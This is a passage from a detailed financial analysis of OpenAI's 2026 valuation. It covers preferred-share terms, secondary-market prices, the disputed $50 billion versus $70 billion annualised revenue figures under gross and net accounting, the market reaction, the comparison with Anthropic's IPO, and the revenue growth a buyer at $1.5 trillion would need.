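A company about to go public generally wants a single class of shares. Most preferred shares therefore convert into ordinary ones automatically in a large enough IPO, even if their owners would rather have their money back. Suppose that both outcomes in the example above were IPOs that triggered this conversion. The investors' tenth of the company would be worth either $150 million or $5 million, an average of $77.5 million, or $7.75 a share. An ordinary share would be worth the same. Investors who foresaw this wouldn't pay $10 a share, and the headline valuation would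 fall to about $775 million.

Uber was close to this case. Its latest investors had few special rights and had to convert in most IPOs, and Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its gap at only 12%. When they assumed that nearly all the companies in their sample would go public, the median gap fell from 37% to 23%.

However, conversion closes the gap only if companies that have lost value still go public. When the researchers assumed that every company worth over $1 billion would list and every other company would be sold or closed, the median rose to 48%. Under that assumption, the investors kept their money-back right in the bad outcomes, where it is valuable.

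A large takeover of OpenAI is hard to imagine. Vodafone's $172 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 1999 is one of the biggest takeovers the researchers mention, and a buyer of OpenAI at half its present valuation would pay more than three times that. Their model treats every exit above $100 billion as an IPO. A plain money-back right would therefore matter mainly if OpenAI collapsed, so the gap between its headline valuation and its value is probably closer to Uber's than to the average. With a 12% gap, the headline valuation would correspond to a value of about $1.1 trillion.

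This estimate could be badly off, because OpenAI hasn't published the terms on which it sold shares in 2026. Its 2025 reorganisation gave existing shareholders the same ordinary kind of stock, but later investors may have received different terms. For example, Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that a right to block an IPO priced below what investors had paid would have raised Uber's gap from 12% to 52%.

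Companies can also offer investors generous terms to support a headline valuation. In August 2008, after failed rocket launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX sold shares at a valuation 36% above its previous one. It promised the new investors that if another company bought it, they would get twice their money back before any other shareholders were paid. Using the model, Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that SpaceX's value had fallen by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since the terms could reflect how hard it was to raise money.

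OpenAI wanted a $1.5 trillion valuation and accepted $1.25 trillion. If it had cared only about the headline valuation, it could have offered investors a guaranteed return in the IPO instead of a lower price. The price cut is a slight reason to think that the deal gave investors few special protections, though they may have demanded both those and a lower price.

### Stock-market and secondary prices

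A listed company's market value is also a share price times a number of shares. But most listed companies have mainly one kind of share, so a single price can reasonably be applied to the whole company. That price also changes whenever the market is open, while a private valuation doesn't change until the next deal. OpenAI's last completed round valued it at $852 billion in March, and that was still its official valuation in October, when investors were discussing a price almost 50% higher.

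Between rounds, some owners sell shares to other investors through brokers and private marketplaces. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 these secondary prices implied a valuation of $908 billion for OpenAI and $1.2 trillion for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure was 7% above the March valuation. Almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares, so buyers could get very few at the $1.2 trillion valuation.

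In August, OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the $852 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. These employees accepted about 6% less than the July secondary price. They may not have had a better offer, because private companies often restrict whom their staff can sell to, and there might not have been enough buyers for $7 billion of shares at the higher price in a market that mostly handles small trades.

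About five weeks later, investors proposed investing in OpenAI at a $1.2 trillion valuation, 32% above the July secondary price. Rapid revenue growth over the summer probably explains a good part of the increase. Some of it could also come from the type of share being sold, since secondary sellers often own ordinary shares and investors in a funding round usually buy preferred ones.

Gornall and Strebulaev give an example of how easily people confuse the two. The marketplace EquityZen advertised ordinary shares in Wish, a shopping platform, at 20.6% less than recent investors had paid for preferred shares. If another company had acquired Wish for $750 million, those investors would have got their money back, and the buyers of the ordinary shares would have got nothing. A secondary-market price below that of the last round therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the shares are a bargain or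 that the business has got worse.

People betting on OpenAI's valuation have to specify which price they mean. The betting site Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will reach $1.25 trillion by the end of 2026. Unless OpenAI goes public first, the contract uses a price published by Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in private companies. EconoTimes pointed out in October that the valuation in a proposed round doesn't by itself determine that price. People who bet that OpenAI would reach $1.25 trillion could therefore lose even if it sold new shares at that valuation.

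### Can the price of 2% value the whole company?

A $30 billion round at $1.4 trillion would have sold 2.1% of OpenAI, and the $11 billion that investors put in in November bought only 0.9%. So small a sale may not establish the value of the other 99%, because the buyers were the investors who found the price most attractive. To sell half the company, OpenAI would have had to persuade much less enthusiastic investors, probably by lowering the price.

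The usual reply is that stock-market values also rest on small sales. On a normal day only a small fraction of a listed company's shares change hands, yet its market value is the latest price multiplied by the total number of shares. This puts the share price in a form that can be compared between companies with different numbers of shares. It isn't a forecast of what the company would fetch if all its owners sold at once.

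A stock-market price partly reflects the views of people who think it is too high, because they can push it down by selling. In a private round, they can only refuse to buy.

In OpenAI's case, investors' refusals helped to bring down both the price and the target for the round, so the round is some evidence of demand. At $1.25 trillion, investors were willing to buy at least $11 billion of shares. In March, OpenAI had obtained commitments for eleven times as much at $852 billion, although most of that came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

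The small size of the round could also matter if the new shares are preferred. In Gornall and Strebulaev's model, the gap is 14% when an investor puts $400 million into a start-up at a $1 billion valuation, and 44% when the investor puts in $10 million. If the company does badly, investors who own few of the shares have more of other shareholders' money to be repaid from. This makes their protection worth more per share, so the price they pay is a poorer guide to the value of the other shares.

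As OpenAI is now set up, an investor could buy most of the shares without getting the power to replace the directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them. So the usual argument that the price of a small stake is too low, because bidders for a whole company usually pay more than the market price to get control, doesn't apply.

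## Annualised revenue and the $20 billion discrepancy

Investors often judge a valuation by comparing it with revenue. For OpenAI, they mostly use annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In early October 2026, while OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, the press reported two figures for its annualised revenue at the end of September, almost $70 billion and almost $50 billion.

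### How companies annualise revenue

The simplest way to annualise revenue is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that OpenAI was bringing in about $1 billion a month in July 2025, or $12 billion annualised. At the start of the year, it was bringing in about $500 million a month, or $6 billion annualised.

Annualising revenue works fairly well for subscriptions. If a million people pay $20 a month, monthly revenue is $20 million and annualised revenue is $240 million. The company will earn about that much over the year as long as new subscribers replace the ones who cancel. Pay-per-use sales are harder to predict. A software firm that spends $1 million on OpenAI's models in September adds $12 million to the annualised figure, even if the money was for a one-off project and the firm spends almost nothing in October.

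OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage revenue based on recent data, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation. Companies can annualise revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. A short period gives a more current figure, but it also lets a company choose an unusually good month or day.

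Annualised revenue can be very different from the revenue a company earned over the past year. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and by July 2026 its annualised revenue was about $65 billion. These numbers can both be accurate, because the first covers a year that ended before most of the growth and the second assumes a full year at one month's rate. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, or $12.4 billion in total, according to the research firm Sacra. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $50 billion by the end of September, about four times that six-month total.

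### The reports of 29 September and 8 October

Axios published the higher figure on 29 September. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that annualised revenue was almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Sales to businesses had more than doubled in that time. Other newsrooms reported similar figures, including CNBC's $68 billion.

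This jump was surprisingly large, because in August the press had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*. Bloomberg's report that OpenAI wanted a $1.4 trillion valuation appeared the same day as the Axios story, so many readers saw the new valuation and the new revenue figure together.

On 8 October the FT reported that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at close to $50 billion in documents for its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Sources soon gave Reuters and CNBC the same number. CNBC's source said OpenAI's managers had presented it to investors, as Wheatley (2026) recounts in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The lower figure therefore had much better support than the higher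 one, which no outlet had attributed to a document.

For sales through cloud providers, Anthropic reports everything the customer pays (gross revenue), while OpenAI reports only its own share (net revenue). According to the FT, the discrepancy arose because OpenAI's investors had restated its revenue in gross terms to compare it with Anthropic's, and the press then reported the result as OpenAI's revenue.

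### One $100 sale under both methods

Suppose a customer pays Amazon's cloud service $100 to use an AI model, and Amazon keeps $16. The AI company can record $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, or it can record $84 of revenue. If it also spends $60 on computing and other costs (an invented number), its accounts look like this:

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
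| Cloud provider's cut | −$16 | Not shown |
| Computing and other costs | −$60 | −$60 |
| Profit | $24 | $24 |

The company's cash and profit are the same under both methods, but its revenue is 19% higher under the gross method. Both methods comply with American accounting standards. Accounting professor Francine McKenna explained that a company's choice depends on its role in the sale, particularly on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

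The $16 is realistic for Anthropic. It pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If that share hasn't changed, switching Anthropic to the net method would lower its annualised revenue for July by only 8%, from $65 billion to about $60 billion.

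Restating OpenAI's revenue had a far larger effect, raising it 40%, from $50 billion to $70 billion. A 16% cut can't explain that, because even if OpenAI made every sale through partners on those terms, its customers would be paying about $59.5 billion. Either the restated figure includes sales from which OpenAI gets much less than 84% of what customers pay, or something other than accounting contributed to the gap.

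Microsoft's sales are an obvious possible explanation for the discrepancy. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to customers of its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI used to receive some of that revenue. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped receiving this share around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. A person with knowledge of the August figure of $40 billion told The Information that it still included revenue from these sales. But if OpenAI gets nothing from an Azure sale, counting that sale as OpenAI revenue doesn't make the company more comparable with Anthropic, which keeps most of what its cloud customers pay. Nobody has published a breakdown of the $20 billion.

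### Who produced the $70 billion figure

Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors at a separate event that its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. The FT attributed the figure to investors, and a source familiar with the documents told CNN that it hadn't come from OpenAI. The Information's source traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after Friar said that annualised revenue grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

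The Information's account suggests that the investor may have made a mistake. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC reported. But the $40 billion figure was for mid-August, when annualised revenue had already grown 35% since the end of June, according to Sacra. Adding the full 70% would count the growth of July and early August twice. Dividing $40 billion by 1.35 gives about $29.6 billion for the end of June, and adding 70% to that gives about $50.4 billion.

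No news outlet has reported that the investor made this mistake, and more sources support the accounting explanation. Both may be partly true, because the $40 billion that the investor probably started from already included the Azure sales. If the gap was purely one of accounting, customers were spending about $70 billion a year on OpenAI's models, with some of it going to partners, whereas an arithmetic mistake would mean that much of that spending never happened.

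OpenAI's responsibility is also unclear. The Information reported that OpenAI didn't dispute the earlier figures, though they circulated for nine days while it was trying to sell shares. But private companies often decline to comment on leaked numbers.

### What the growth rates measure

Growth of around 70% is compatible with both revenue figures. An increase from $30 billion to $50 billion is 67%, and one from $40 billion to $70 billion is 75%. If an investor believed OpenAI had started the quarter at $40 billion and heard only the growth rate, they would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

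According to CNBC's source, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77%, and the enterprise part of it 107%. Wheatley describes this as growth during the third quarter. 鲍's Chinese account of the same news, *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, describes it as growth from a year earlier. That can't be right, because it would put annualised revenue at about $28 billion in September 2025, and OpenAI had reached only $20 billion by the end of that year.

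If the 77% growth is measured from the end of June, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $28 billion at that point. That fits its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which is equivalent to $26.8 billion a year, because a growing company should end a quarter slightly above its average. The $50 billion figure is therefore consistent with the revenue OpenAI had reported.

Landymore gives a third growth rate, 50% between the second and third quarters. This probably compares total revenue in the two quarters. If so, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised, close to the midpoint between $28 billion and $50 billion.

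| Date | Annualised revenue | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | Sacra |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | OpenAI, $2 billion a month times 12 |
| End of June | About $28 billion | Calculated from $50 billion and 77% growth |
| End of July | About $30 billion | OpenAI's investor documents, in 鲍 |
| Mid-August | Over $40 billion | Bloomberg and The Information, in Dina; includes Azure sales |
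| End of September | Almost $70 billion | Mills; investors' estimate |
| End of September | Almost $50 billion | FT, in Hürriyet Daily News; net |
| End of November | About $50 billion | Wall Street Journal, in Forlini |

The July figure is a little low. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said annualised revenue had risen more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. A 20% rise from $28 billion would give almost $34 billion at the end of the month. Rounding may explain some of the difference, or Brockman may have been using the basis that included Azure sales.

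OpenAI achieved this growth while AI was getting cheaper. Benzinga reported in August that prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. Where OpenAI's own prices fell, usage must have grown faster than revenue.

### The fall in share prices on 8 October

OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors worried by the FT's report sold shares in its suppliers and other AI companies. Oracle, which has contracts worth billions of dollars to provide OpenAI with computing capacity, fell 5.5% that day. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, Intel 5.3% and Nvidia 2.9%. Some smaller data-centre suppliers reportedly fell further, including two makers of optical components, Applied Optoelectronics (13%) and Coherent (almost 10%).

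The Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Reports of a 1.4% fall in the Nasdaq probably refer to the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, for which *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026) gives that figure. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 had opened lower before the FT published its story, so the story can't account for the whole decline, though the selling accelerated afterwards.

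A correction to OpenAI's revenue could take billions of dollars off the value of other companies, because investors treat annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest sign of demand for AI and use it to justify spending on data centres. OpenAI also has to pay suppliers such as Oracle out of the revenue it keeps, so even if customers were spending $70 billion, the money that went to Microsoft or Amazon wouldn't help it do so.

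American technology futures, contracts that track where share prices are heading, rebounded the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). That same Friday, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, mainly because of growth in sales to businesses. OpenAI had shared this forecast with investors in the funding round. This time, $70 billion was a target for December, and reaching it from $50 billion would take growth of 40% in three months.

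### Revenue multiples

A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its yearly or annualised revenue. OpenAI's multiple depended heavily on which of the three revenue figures an investor used:

| Annualised revenue | Multiple at $1.5 trillion | Multiple at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (August reports) | 37.5 | 31 |
| $50 billion (end of September, net) | 30 | 25 |
| $70 billion (investors' estimate) | 21 | 18 |

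When OpenAI's $1.5 trillion asking price became public in mid-September, the latest revenue figure in the press was $40 billion, which put the price at 37.5 times revenue. Two weeks later, a figure of $70 billion appeared to lower the multiple to about 21. If that figure had been right, the asking price would have been far easier to defend.

The correction had the opposite effect on the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was proposing by then, raising it from 20 to 28 times annualised revenue. An investor who had believed the $70 billion figure and been willing to pay 20 times revenue should now have offered only $1 trillion. The eventual cut, to $1.25 trillion, was much smaller, which suggests that the investors who set the price either hadn't relied on the $70 billion figure or expected OpenAI to reach it soon.

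In March, investors paid about 35 times annualised revenue ($852 billion divided by $24 billion). At $1.25 trillion, they were paying a higher share price but only 25 times revenue, because revenue had roughly doubled while the valuation had risen by less than half.

A growing company also looks cheaper when its valuation is compared with annualised revenue rather than calendar-year revenue. If OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and keeps to an annualised pace of $50 billion in the fourth, its revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion. On that basis, $1.5 trillion is 43 times revenue and $1.25 trillion is 36 times. A comparison with a listed company is valid only if both multiples use the same kind of revenue and both companies count partner sales the same way.

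### Two months without growth

On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. According to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, one of the newspaper's sources said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal projection for the quarter.

If $50 billion was 20% below plan, the plan was about $62.5 billion. That is almost exactly where OpenAI would have been at the end of November if it had grown steadily from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December. The shortfall therefore seems to be measured against the forecast OpenAI gave investors in October. The year-end result isn't known yet, as EconoTimes points out in *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026), but OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December to meet the forecast.

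The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked it, and one recommended a competing Anthropic model for coding. The model's reception explains at most part of the problem, because OpenAI only released GPT-6.2 in mid-November and revenue had already failed to grow in October. OpenAI had also delayed an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't meet the company's safety standards, so customers had little new to buy in October. According to the sources, neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped.

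Shares fell again on 4 December. CoreWeave lost 12% and Nvidia 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. It said its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw large opportunities in cybersecurity. Annualised advertising revenue has grown from $100 million in March to $3 billion, but is still only 6% of total revenue. OpenAI also told Fortune that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. That growth came before the two flat months, and OpenAI didn't dispute in its published statements that revenue had stopped growing since.

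## The case for $1.5 trillion and the objections to it

OpenAI never published an argument for its asking price. The reasons reported in September, demand for Codex and the two latest models, suggest that revenue would grow, but they don't lead to any particular valuation. To get from them to $1.5 trillion, an investor needs something like the following premises:

1. Demand for OpenAI's products was accelerating.
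2. Anthropic, which investors valued very highly, was a fair comparison.
3. OpenAI's future profits could be large enough to reward someone who bought at $1.5 trillion.

Either the comparison with Anthropic or OpenAI's future profits might justify the price on its own. Both depend on demand, because if OpenAI stops growing, it won't be comparable with Anthropic or earn the necessary profits in time.

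### Demand for Codex and the new models

OpenAI grew slowly until the summer. Brockman said in November that the first half of the year had been sluggish and that growth picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, as Deutscher reports. He also credited the coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an application for office tasks. The quarterly revenue of the two companies fits his account:

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
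|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | | 18% | About 50% |
| Anthropic | $4.8 billion | $10.9 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | | 127% | 55% |

Anthropic was growing several times as fast as OpenAI in the spring, but by the summer they were growing at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's first two quarterly figures come from Sacra, and the third comes from *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's first two come from the newsletter A Letter a Day, and the second of these is a forecast. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took the third from Anthropic's IPO filing.

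OpenAI apparently grew partly by taking market share from Anthropic. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for publishing his valuations of companies, reviewed Anthropic's filing in October. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of computing capacity, and customers switching to cheaper open models. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had to reassure large investors about the slowdown before the IPO, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. This is better evidence than OpenAI's own account of its success, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the slowdown.

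Codex mattered to investors because programmers can spend far more on AI than other users do. Anthropic's enterprise users who didn't use its coding tool, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those who used it spent about 20 times as much, according to an Anthropic filing cited in the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month still pays $20 after doubling the time they spend on it, but costs OpenAI more to serve.

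The Straits Times reported that at the end of September OpenAI introduced a $500 subscription and lowered some usage limits on its $200 plan. Companies usually have strong demand when they can charge their heaviest users more, but OpenAI may also have been short of computing capacity.

In September, OpenAI had good evidence that demand was accelerating but much less evidence that the acceleration would last. It released GPT-6 Astra that month, at most 16 days before the New York Times reported the $1.5 trillion asking price. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale for about three months by then.

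The objection that demand wouldn't last became much stronger in November. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, one of the early testers who disliked GPT-6.2, found it almost unusable for really complex tasks. Altman conceded on the day of its release that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to work with. Demand also looked weaker on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for an estimated 5.9% of spending there in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra the same number of days after its release.

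虎嗅网 also describes how quickly competitors caught up with GPT-6 Astra. At its release, the model tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in an independent test of general ability, at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 at 40% of the price. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 accounted for 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter, a larger share than GPT-6 Astra ever had. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

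A defender of OpenAI's price can reply that OpenRouter's data exaggerate these swings. Its customers are developers who can change models in minutes, and the data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and OpenAI's direct contracts with businesses. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, about twice the number in March. On the same day it expanded its partnership with the software company Salesforce, which is giving all its developers and office staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex.

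These gains are real, but they hadn't yet increased revenue, which was flat in October and November. OpenAI's managers seem to agree. The day after the announcement, Brockman told staff in a memo that until the IPO, the company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. The new measure favours projects that bring in money soon.

Friar said on 3 December that investors' second-biggest concern, after trust, was how OpenAI would make money from consumers. She pointed to advertising, whose annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month. But OpenAI calculated the $3 billion by annualising its advertising revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest US online shopping days of the year.

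The evidence since September has weakened OpenAI's claim about demand more than any other part of its case. Customers who moved to OpenAI within weeks of a good release left just as quickly when competitors released something better or cheaper. The summer's growth was real, but an investor paying for many years of growth needed a reason to think OpenAI would also win most later rounds of competition. A strong model in 2027 could restore growth, as GPT-5.6 Sol did after the slow first half, without making it any more secure.

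### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious company to compare with OpenAI because both sell access to models they train themselves, often to the same customers. In October, Damodaran expected investors to price both IPOs mainly on measures such as annualised revenue rather than estimates of future profits.

In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 22 times its annualised revenue, based on the $10.9 billion expected for the second quarter. On 19 November Anthropic went public at $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion, which was again about 22 times the annualised revenue of its latest quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth just under $900 billion.

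Anthropic's share price then moved so much that the comparison changed almost every week. The shares opened at $111.50, more than a third above the $83 offer price. By the end of the second trading day they had fallen a fifth from their opening price, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*. By 26 November they were below the offer price. A week later they had reached a new high of $123.20, according to Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. On 4 December they were 45% above the offer price.

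| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue | OpenAI at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | About $1.5 trillion | 22 | $0.89 trillion |
| $111.50 (opening, 19 November) | About $2.0 trillion | 30 | $1.19 trillion |
| About $120 (4 December) | About $2.2 trillion | 32 | $1.29 trillion |
| About $140 (not reached) | About $2.5 trillion | 37.5 | $1.5 trillion |

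These figures are slightly unfair to OpenAI because Anthropic counts cloud sales gross. Counting both companies' cloud sales net would raise OpenAI's valuations in the first three rows by roughly 9%, but they would still be below $1.5 trillion.

Nobody had these numbers in September, but investors could do a similar calculation. Anthropic's rumoured IPO valuation was then $2 trillion, about 31 times its July annualised revenue of $65 billion. Applying that multiple to the $40 billion that the press was reporting for OpenAI gives $1.23 trillion, close to the $1.2 trillion that investors proposed. The match may be a coincidence, since the reports don't explain how the investors reached their figure, but even a favourable comparison with Anthropic supported their price rather than OpenAI's $1.5 trillion.

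To reach $1.5 trillion, OpenAI needed investors to pay more for each dollar of its revenue than for each dollar of Anthropic's. One argument for paying more was that OpenAI's growth was speeding up while Anthropic's slowed. Another was that Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers, while OpenAI has tens of millions of subscribers. By Damodaran's reading, five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI might also earn more from people it already serves, because most ChatGPT users still pay nothing.

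OpenAI's losses are the main argument for a lower multiple. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million, according to FT figures in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost about three cents. The companies' accounting differs, and OpenAI's figure includes staff pay in shares, but these differences are unlikely to explain a loss 24 times as large.

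Igor Pejic (2026), who writes about technology investing, concludes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI can't expect anything like Anthropic's price. He asks why any investor would choose OpenAI's shares over Anthropic's without a very heavy discount. He thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the previous one). In his view, an IPO would probably value OpenAI far below $1.25 trillion, which would bring in comparatively little cash and undermine the company's story about its future.

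Pejic's evidence for this is better on the businesses than on the share price. He argues that Anthropic's debut left investors cautious because the shares didn't shoot up, but they were 45% above the offer price on the day his article appeared. Forlini took the same rise as a sign that OpenAI's IPO could go well if the company sorted out its problems and picked the right moment.

Pejic also cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, nearly double OpenAI's share. Terrats lists Menlo among the few venture capital firms whose Anthropic stakes are worth more than ten times what they paid, so it isn't a neutral source. Anthropic's much larger revenue and much smaller loss don't depend on that estimate.

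Investors who own shares in both companies have also argued for a wide gap. One said the two valuations "shouldn't be within 20%" of each other, in a remark translated from 东方财富网's *专家警示：AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”，OpenAI万亿上市难度很大！* (2026). At Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was only 17% lower than Anthropic's. By 4 December it was about 43% lower, although OpenAI's valuation hadn't changed. Two other investors told the FT that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved soon.

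Anthropic's high share price in December is a weak basis for valuing other companies. Pejic attributes the price's recovery to Anthropic's inclusion in a large stock index, which requires some funds to buy its shares, and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Neither is much evidence of OpenAI's revenue. Terrats, whose firm builds its products on Anthropic's models, notes that 11 of the 15 biggest American IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price a year later.

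### What a buyer at $1.5 trillion needed to believe

A comparison with Anthropic can only show whether OpenAI was expensive relative to Anthropic. If both were too expensive, an investor could lose money on either. The alternative is to start from the price and work out how large OpenAI's business would have to become:

revenue needed = price × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ (profit multiple × profit margin)

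Suppose an investor buys at $1.5 trillion and wants to earn 15% a year for five years, a fairly high return that allows for the risk. After five years the company has to be worth 1.5 × 1.15⁵, or about $3 trillion. If investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it needs to earn about $121 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit after costs and taxes, it needs about $483 billion in revenue. To reach that from $50 billion, revenue has to grow 57% a year.

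In each of the rows below, one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Revenue needed | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $483 billion | 57% |
| Price of $1.25 trillion | $402 billion | 52% |
| Return of 10% a year | $387 billion | 51% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $805 billion | 74% |
| Value of 14 times profit | $862 billion | 77% |
| Dilution of 14.3% | $563 billion | 62% |
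| Ten years in place of five | $971 billion | 35% |

The valuation that OpenAI and its investors argued about for six weeks matters less than the profit margin. Cutting the valuation from $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion lowers the necessary growth by five percentage points, while a 15% margin raises it by 17 points.

The dilution row uses the percentage of the company that OpenAI sold in its March round. OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2027 too, so it will probably sell more shares, borrow, or do both before it earns a profit.

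The multiple of 14 comes from a similar calculation Damodaran did for Anthropic in August. His NYU Stern slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, start from a price of $2 trillion, a return of 10% a year and an after-tax operating margin of 30%. He finds Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue in ten years, or close to $2 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $5.2 trillion in ten years, which is about 14 times the profit on $1.2 trillion of revenue.

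A multiple of 14 is reasonable for a company in a mature market, where profits no longer grow quickly. Using 25 means assuming that investors will still expect fast growth from OpenAI in 2031, when it would already have almost ten times its present revenue. That could happen, but assuming it makes the basic calculation rather generous to OpenAI.

Growth of 57% a year would be much slower than OpenAI's growth so far. The company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, and has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. Steady growth of 57% from the present $50 billion would bring 2027 revenue to about $63 billion. If OpenAI did take in $105 billion that year, it could reach $483 billion in 2031 by growing 46% a year.

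The 2027 forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's autumn revenue, however. To earn $105 billion over the year from a starting annualised rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow about 12% every month and finish 2027 at an annualised rate of about $190 billion. If it had entered the year at $70 billion, as it told investors in October it would, it would have needed to finish at only about $150 billion. By the time of the newer forecast, OpenAI seems to have expected little growth before the new year. It put fourth-quarter revenue at nearly $13 billion, or about $52 billion annualised.

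A buyer's return can depend heavily on next year's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ten-year return on buying Anthropic at $2 trillion, assuming that after next year its revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, which assumes the third quarter's slowdown continues, the buyer would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% paid by US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the return would be between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is at least as uncertain, and outsiders can't check it against published accounts.

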